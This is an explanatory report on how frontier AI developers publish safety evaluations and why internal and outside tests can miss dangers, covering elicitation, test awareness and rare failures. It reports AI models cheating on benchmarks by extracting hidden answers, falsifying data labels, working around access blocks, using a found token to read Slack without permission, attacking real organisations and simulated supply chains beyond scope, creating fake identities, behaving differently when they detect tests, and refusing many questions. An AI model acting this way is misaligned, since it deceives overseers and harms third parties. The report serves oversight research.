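The reports met a much smaller share of the criteria for individual tests than in this combined result. For any one test, Claude 4's report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria, and Gemini's no more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for one on biological threats.

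An omission can change what readers conclude from a safety report. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its abilities were worrying. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

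OpenAI's report on o3 shows how a test's format can hide a model's progress. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of a virology test, in which the model picked one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version in which a model had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have wrongly concluded that the company's models had stopped improving at virology. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the report came out, so OpenAI did not deliberately depart from it.

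None of the three reports included a sample question, a full description of the elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have disproved the company's conclusion. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes elicitation much better, but its section on chemical and biological risks still has no sample question and answer, and no statement of what would have disproved the CB-2 verdict.

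The researchers scored only three reports, using their own standard, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. They also think reports have generally become more detailed. But because they picked some of the best reports, the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

### Results before and after safeguards

If a company publishes only the results of tests run with safeguards on, readers can see how well the safeguards work but not how dangerous the model would be without them. A model can pass these tests and still be very dangerous if someone bypasses its safeguards or steals its weights. Tests run without safeguards show what the model could do in those cases.

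*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, showed the difference with models that are now old. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

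| Model | Correct answers to harmless questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 looked equally dangerous on the knowledge test, and o1 looked as safe as Gemini on the compliance test despite having scored far higher on knowledge. Only the two results together show that GPT-4o combined high knowledge with weak refusals, and that o1 would become much more dangerous than Gemini if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues stress that this was a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation.

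The companies' reports at the time were uneven. OpenAI reported what o1 could do both with few refusals and with safeguards. Anthropic reported what Claude 3 and 3.5 could do with few refusals, but not how well the safeguards worked. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only results with safeguards.

Some of this has improved. Anthropic's 2026 card lists the configuration used in each test and reports separately on how well the safeguards hold up. OpenAI now recommends that evaluators separate claims about what a model can do from claims about how well its safeguards resist attack.

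### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

STREAM deals with one kind of safety test, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford, measures how open companies are in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and its use and effects after release. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

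The average score in this third edition, published in December 2025, was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score of 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a very bad ranking but have little reason to aim for a good one.

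Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six.

The researchers changed the indicators for the 2025 edition and made several of them harder to satisfy, so the 17-point drop doesn't show how much more secretive companies became in a year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74%. This matters because much of the improvement in 2024 came from information that companies first published in those reports. A company that declines to submit one is being less open, but it hasn't necessarily removed anything it had already made public.

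Some companies, however, have stopped disclosing information they used to share. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Companies were most secretive about the data and computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the models' economic effects. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet for o3 and o4-mini, gives "Not disclosed" for the size of the training data, the computing power used in the final training run and the energy that run consumed. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

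Some of this, such as whether a company discloses its water use, does not matter for catastrophic risk. The findings on evaluation are more relevant. Companies published many test results but often gave too little detail about their methods for anyone to reproduce them, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has already seen the questions may score higher than its abilities warrant. In a test of dangerous abilities, that error is cautious because it overstates the danger, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable.

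Poor documentation is also common outside safety testing. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* describes a database of published benchmark results, 78% of which lack at least one detail of how the test was set up.

### Late and missing reports

Sometimes the safety report is late or does not exist. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a research tool powered by o3, in February 2025. Bowen and colleagues record that OpenAI rated the model "medium" risk and promised to publish a system card, its safety report, later. OpenAI published a card for the tool later that month and the o3 card on 16 April. When a card is late, people use the model before outsiders can examine the case for its safety.

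The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety evaluation for it. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but reported the outcome in a single vague sentence. Both companies let anyone download these models, so they could not withdraw them if a later test revealed a danger. Reed and colleagues note that when they chose their sample in 2025, some companies had published no report for their flagship models.

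### The case for keeping some of it secret

Developers have three main reasons for withholding details. Some details could help an attacker, because a precise account of how a model might contribute to a biological weapon is also partly a guide to using the model to make one. Others are trade secrets, including the techniques that get the best performance out of a model. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. OpenAI's recommendations for evaluation reports apply only "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

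These are good reasons, but they explain only some of the omissions. The number of questions in a test is rarely sensitive, and Reed and colleagues observe that companies could often copy it, or the human experts' scores, from the paper that introduced the benchmark. A company can print one sample question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in an earlier study. IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can be much more open, although IBM has less to hide because it does not build frontier models.

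Lawsuits may also discourage companies from discussing their training data. Wan and colleagues point to copyright litigation over such data, including a case Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

When information really is sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would check it and publish a statement in the developer's report. Readers would not see the dangerous details, but they would know that someone outside the company had reviewed them.

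In its 2026 card, Anthropic says that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. Part of the evidence is a set of internal measures, but the public cannot check many of them because Anthropic considers them sensitive and removed them from the public version of its August risk report.

Brundage and colleagues accept much of the case for confidentiality. They expect non-public information to become more important, because developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally and because criminals and hostile states can exploit what companies publish. They add that much of the evidence takes an expert to interpret. They conclude that publication alone cannot establish trust, and that outsiders need access to what companies cannot publish.

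A company whose report met every STREAM criterion would still have run the tests and written the report itself, so readers could not tell whether it had softened or left out bad results. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A better reporting template would not have stopped a company that was willing to falsify or hide its results.

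Publication still lets people criticise a company without its permission, which a confidential audit cannot do. The LessWrong reviewers could question the budget for Anthropic's RNA test only because Anthropic had published it.

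## Why can a company's internal tests miss a danger?

A company's internal tests can miss a danger because the tests measure badly, or because the people running them are biased or look at too little. Outside testers can correct for bias, but a faulty test will mislead them too, so the test itself has to be fixed.

Internal tests can miss a danger because the tests themselves are flawed. They may fail to draw out a model's full abilities, the model may detect that it is being tested, the tests may be too easy or open to cheating, and samples may be too small to catch rare behaviour. Outside testers face the same problems unless they have better methods or deeper access to the model. Independence helps more with commercial pressure, groupthink, and tests that cover only the product a company sells.

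### Weak elicitation

How much of a model's ability a test reveals depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at attacking simulated computer networks when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session, so that the model kept the information it needed. A tester with a simpler harness would have underestimated how dangerous the model was.

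To show that a model stays below a danger threshold, a company needs an upper limit on its abilities, but tests establish only a lower limit. When the UK AI Security Institute increased the budget in its hacking test tenfold, the model was still improving at the largest budget, so nobody knows where it would have levelled off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released that September, describes the company's own capability results as a "lower bound".

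Refusals can similarly hide what a model is able to do. One of OpenAI's biological tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and a score of 80% counts as worrying. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused or sidestepped many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%, which the company treats as a cautious upper estimate. For some tests of more extreme biological abilities, OpenAI used a version of the model that does not refuse.

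Outside testers are often less able than the company to draw out a model's full ability, since some get only a few days of capped access. They may not know which tools suit a new model best, either. OpenAI says it now gives them guidance on this and asks them to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its coding tool. SecureBio, which tested Astra's biological abilities, also received a version that does not refuse biology questions. A specialist organisation may know its subject better than the company does, but it needs this kind of access to use that knowledge.

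### Test awareness

A model that recognises a test might act more carefully than in real use because it expects to be graded, or less carefully because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real.

One way to measure this is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over training.

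Apollo also tested Astra for deception and sabotage shortly before its release. References to being in a test appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same level of reasoning effort. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

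These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show a single rise from 2% to 50.6%. Comparisons within one set of tests are more reliable, and most show test awareness increasing. Anthropic looks for signs of it in a model's internal activity as well as in its reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1. Test awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of that model's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

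Written reasoning can understate test awareness because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK institute, therefore asked 12 models directly to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise.

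The evidence on whether test awareness changes behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an artificial environment that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs began the prompt with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

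Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six models in which OpenAI found the opposite effect. The researchers compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use of Codex. Depending on the model, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet they respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test.

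The likely explanation is that many of the models misjudged what the test was for. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred the purpose, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Test awareness may therefore have made these models look worse than they were. However, the test cases only roughly matched real ones, and the sample was small, at six models.

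*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other research, by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little influence on what they did. Testers can't simply correct for an effect whose size and direction vary this much. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 noticed tests but gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

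Test awareness also makes good results hard to interpret. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassured it, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

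Outside testers can run into the same problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being evaluated that the results were unreliable. Independence may have made it easier for the tester to say so, but the tester still had no reliable test.

More realistic tests help. OpenAI had Astra redo 54,218 past tasks from the company's own staff, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity so that the model behaves in a test as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. But outsiders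 can use these methods on a frontier model only if its developer gives them access to records of real use or to the model's internals.

### Tests that are too easy or that models cheat on

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest level of effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of published flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one.

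A careful company will assume the worst when a model gets full marks on a test of dangerous abilities, but the test can't show how much more dangerous the next model is. The company then needs a harder test and has to decide what score on it would be worrying. OpenAI introduced three new tests of biological design with Astra and admits that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one test it also used a statistical baseline. Astra scored below the threshold on all three, but the uncertainty about the thresholds makes those results less reassuring.

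Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a tougher version of one hacking benchmark would need unpublished software flaws. These can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and he would be bidding for them against the Russian and North Korean governments.

A model can also do well on a test by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such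 attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first scoring method but within it under the other two.

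METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and produces a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

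METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Its outside assessment therefore depended partly on the developer's own evidence. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication.

All of these scoring methods depend on the tester finding the cheating. Anthropic corrected its published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a web-research benchmark after an improved check found answers that the model had reached without solving the problems as intended. The first check had missed three of them in one set-up, and the new one flagged 11 in another. The corrections changed each score by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but corrections can be much larger. Human reviewers at METR found enough cheating by GPT-5.4 to cut its estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to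 about 6.

METR's difficulties are good evidence that using independent testers doesn't solve this problem. Outsiders can write private tests that no model has seen in training, but they also need to see how a model reached its answers. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol's full written reasoning, but Apollo did not, which is why Apollo compared Astra's test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in the sample

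A model that behaves well in every test may still misbehave occasionally, and a simple calculation shows how often. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction *p* of all runs. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

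When a tester sees no failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. But a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 failures in 100,000 uses, and popular models handle far more than 100,000 requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure.

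When Apollo tested Astra on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had done so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs were enough to reveal the problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would have had an 84% chance of missing it in Astra. As models improve, testers need larger samples to find the faults that remain.

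Apollo also ran 20,000 versions of the task in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing in any of them. By the same calculation, its true rate of falsification in that situation could still be as high as 0.015%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use and that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. A thousand runs of one scenario are also weak evidence about other scenarios. For example, in one test Astra never tried to get round a block from a second model that reviews its commands. In another, it faced barriers such as "access denied" messages and tried to work around them in 19% of runs at maximum effort. OpenAI notes that these were mostly low-stakes situations without the usual safeguards.

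A company's announcement can make a perfect test score sound more conclusive than it is. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach. The system card, discussing what appears to be the same test, warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. The test involved only two decoy services and unusually hard hacking tasks. OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of such limitations six days after the release.

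Replaying real tasks gives better evidence because the situations are more varied and closer to actual use. OpenAI's monitoring system gave none of the 54,218 replayed tasks its highest severity rating, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor misses nothing, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is about one in 18,000 tasks. The system flagged 34 tasks, or about 63 per 100,000, at the next level down, which includes deleting stored data without permission and disabling monitoring.

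The same arithmetic applies to outside testers, who usually have fewer runs. Apollo could collect large samples partly because OpenAI gave it high-capacity access for two of its three days. Testers who share a capped connection can't collect samples that large, and no outsider can replay real tasks unless the company supplies the records.

### Testing the public product but not the internal one

A model that staff use inside the company may have access to the company's code and passwords. Tests of the public product may reveal little about how that model would behave with such access.

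In one example from OpenAI's replay of internal tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model searched a running service's settings, found a secret access token and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat system, without asking permission. Testing Astra as an ordinary chatbot could not have revealed this behavior, because the model would have had no such service to search.

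The reverse mismatch is also possible. OpenAI cautions that the replay is a better guide to Astra's behaviour inside the company than to its safety among the public, who use it for different things. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part of a system and draw a conclusion about the whole. They want auditors to cover internal deployment, security and how the company makes decisions, as well as its models.

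Anthropic's recent releases show how much a company's internal and public models can differ. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that Anthropic has an internal model different from Mythos 5.2, and that METR tested an early relative of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version. For the internal model, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore could not be confident in its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for autonomous AI research. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because it depends on the internal model and Mythos 5.2 having similar abilities, as thezvi believes they do.

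A developer can close much of this gap itself. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and then to go through a period of restricted use before wider internal release. An independent assessor can also close the gap if it can choose what to examine. METR's work at Anthropic shows that companies sometimes allow this. If a company invites an assessor to test only the version it is about to release, the assessor will miss the same things as the company's own staff.

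### Commercial pressure and groupthink

Testing a model requires judgment about which scenarios to use, when to stop looking, whether an odd result is a real problem or a software bug, and what score would be worrying. People who want a launch to go ahead can lean towards the convenient answer each time without lying. thezvi writes that Anthropic's threshold decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers data, sees that the numbers have gone up and then decides whether they are high enough. But he agrees with most of those decisions, including that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the CB-2 threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

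Groupthink can have the same effect without any commercial motive. People who have built a model together share beliefs about how it behaves, and those beliefs may shape how they design tests and read the results. Outsiders can make this mistake too. When peralice first ran a benchmark on Fable 5.2, the model appeared to cheat so rarely that it seemed almost unbelievably honest. The automatic graders flagged some cheating, but the flags looked like errors until a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. A second group of testers is useful mainly because it may start from different assumptions.

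It is hard to show that commercial pressure changed a particular test result, and some of the visible evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, which required it to add costly safeguards. It also published Apollo's doubts about the alignment results in its own system card.

Independence helps most with this kind of bias, because an outsider has no launch date to meet and no stake in the model's success. But that advantage shrinks if the outsider depends on the company's goodwill for access, or if the company influences the timing, scope and publication of the assessment, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

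## What have outside testers found that the developers had not?

Outside testers have found flaws in safeguards that developers had missed, mistakes in how developers assessed their models, and bad behaviour in a model that had looked much safer in its developer's own test. But in some of the best-known cases, the developer already had most of the evidence, and the outsiders mainly described it more accurately to the public. The effect of these findings on what companies do is harder to show, because companies rarely disclose how they responded.

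Some outsiders run new tests on a model. Others examine the evidence and methods behind a developer's conclusion, a practice OpenAI calls "methodology review" in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A few ask several companies the same questions. A finding's value depends on whether the developer already knew about it, whether it changed a decision, and whether the public could tell.

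### New tests of a model

Tests of safeguards give the clearest results. Government testers attack a model's safeguards as a criminal might and tell the developer which attacks work. If an attack works on a model about to go on sale, that is good evidence that the developer had missed it, since a company that knew of the attack would have had good reason to block it.

AISI and CAISI have both found such flaws, and developers have fixed them before release. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes' work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse with "concrete improvements in our systems". In summer 2025, CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. Combined with a trick that hijacks the model, they could let an attacker take over a session and pose as the user on other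 websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

OpenAI changed its products in response to these findings, but it has not said that any finding delayed a launch. The public knows about the findings mostly because the company chose to describe them, and readers can't tell from a phrase like "concrete improvements" how serious the flaws were.

Good access helps testers find such problems. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early snapshots of the model. Those working on cybersecurity and biology could test it with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read its written reasoning.

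Other tests examine what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to break into three connected simulated environments. Some of the agents also acted against real people and organisations.

UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

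AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. The agents therefore did not have to escape from anything. But OpenAI explains in its response that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds.

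As far as AISI knows, the attempts failed and did no real harm. It is unclear how far the models understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI still called the most serious case its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

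OpenAI already knew of the general problem from the Hugging Face breach earlier that month. AISI added a count under known conditions, which showed that two of the seven models took all the actions it counted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester announced similar cases on the same day. The effect on the developers' decisions is less clear. OpenAI's response described the conditions and noted that the other 17 actions involved another company's models.

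The software developer Simon Willison criticised the set-up because a government institute had accidentally attacked outside organisations while running models with their safety filters off. His criticism is fair and applies to all testing of this kind, since outside testers can lose control of a model too. The conditions are also closer to internal deployment than to ordinary use, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would see.

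AISI's next result, in September, came from a full simulation, so no real people were involved. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again with the cyber classifiers off. Without being asked to, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The targets were outside the models' permitted scope, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), which reported these results.

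This seems to contradict OpenAI's own results. OpenAI says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Astra never went outside that scope in the company's test with decoy services.

Both results could be right. OpenAI's decoy test covered only a narrow range of temptations, and AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 16%. Astra would score 29.2% and Sol 6.3%, and the gap would come entirely from Astra's greater skill. These success rates are invented, and the published percentages don't show how much of the gap comes from skill. Either way, Astra was more likely to do damage under AISI's conditions, and someone who read only OpenAI's result would have expected the opposite.

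OpenAI launched Astra knowing about such outside results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without getting it. The launch announcement left these findings out, so the public could learn of them only by reading the longer system card. Socket sells software security, so it has some commercial interest in such attacks.

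Outside tests can also confirm what the developer already knew. The security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking skills and found a sharp improvement overall, but not in every skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. Its score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%.

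Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own "Critical" rating was at least as severe, since a model can reach that level by attacking hardened systems. However, Irregular and OpenAI may define "hardened" differently.

### Reviews of a developer's methods

Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone could download and train further. To find out whether someone could retrain the model to become dangerous, OpenAI tried to do so itself, focusing on biology, chemistry and hacking. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment for such experiments, so OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its methods instead.

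METR received an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on an older model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and considered six of them highly urgent. OpenAI had limited the scope in advance to improvements relevant to catastrophic risk that it could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether the model should be released.

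OpenAI says that it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own count adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **8** |

OpenAI did better on the urgent recommendations. METR judged that it had implemented five of the six and partly addressed the last.

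Several of these concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the human experts on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model that beat them on this one too might be close to OpenAI's "High" danger level. METR asked for more checks on the test, an earlier version of which overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data to better prepare the retrained model for the test.

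The review improved the experiments, but it is impossible to tell whether it could have changed the decision to release the model, because OpenAI did not tell METR what results would put a model in the "High" category. When METR asked, OpenAI first replied that it used a holistic process and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did not share them. Without them, METR could check how well OpenAI measured the model but not how OpenAI reached its verdict from the measurements.

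The public can follow this case unusually well because OpenAI and METR each published an account of which recommendations OpenAI adopted, though METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and response options to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

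METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A company that relies on the same kind of survey for its next model could easily be wrong.

METR caught a mistake and a weak argument that Anthropic had let through, but it found no new information, since Anthropic already had all the survey answers. The model was already out, so the review could not affect the original release, but METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In March, METR (2026) had viewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk more favourably, judging that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

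Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who work only from a company's own report can spot a bad argument, but they may not notice evidence that the company left out.

### Comparisons across companies

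Comparing different companies' models shows whether a problem is one developer's mistake or common to the industry. In an early attempt in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests designed to make models state falsehoods. These refusals made the models less likely to mislead people, but also less useful.

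The exercise mattered because each company applied tests that the other had not designed. But the companies were rivals, not independent assessors, and the models were already on sale, so the results could not affect their release. Both companies have since replaced those models many times.

Public comparisons can also be less informative than they look, because a long list of testers shows that a company gave outsiders access but shows little about what they found. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared which outsiders had tested companies' models before release. One entry lists at least nine testers, including SecureBio, METR, Apollo, AISI and CAISI, but the company itself wrote the summary of their main findings.

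METR ran a more ambitious pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, along with information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

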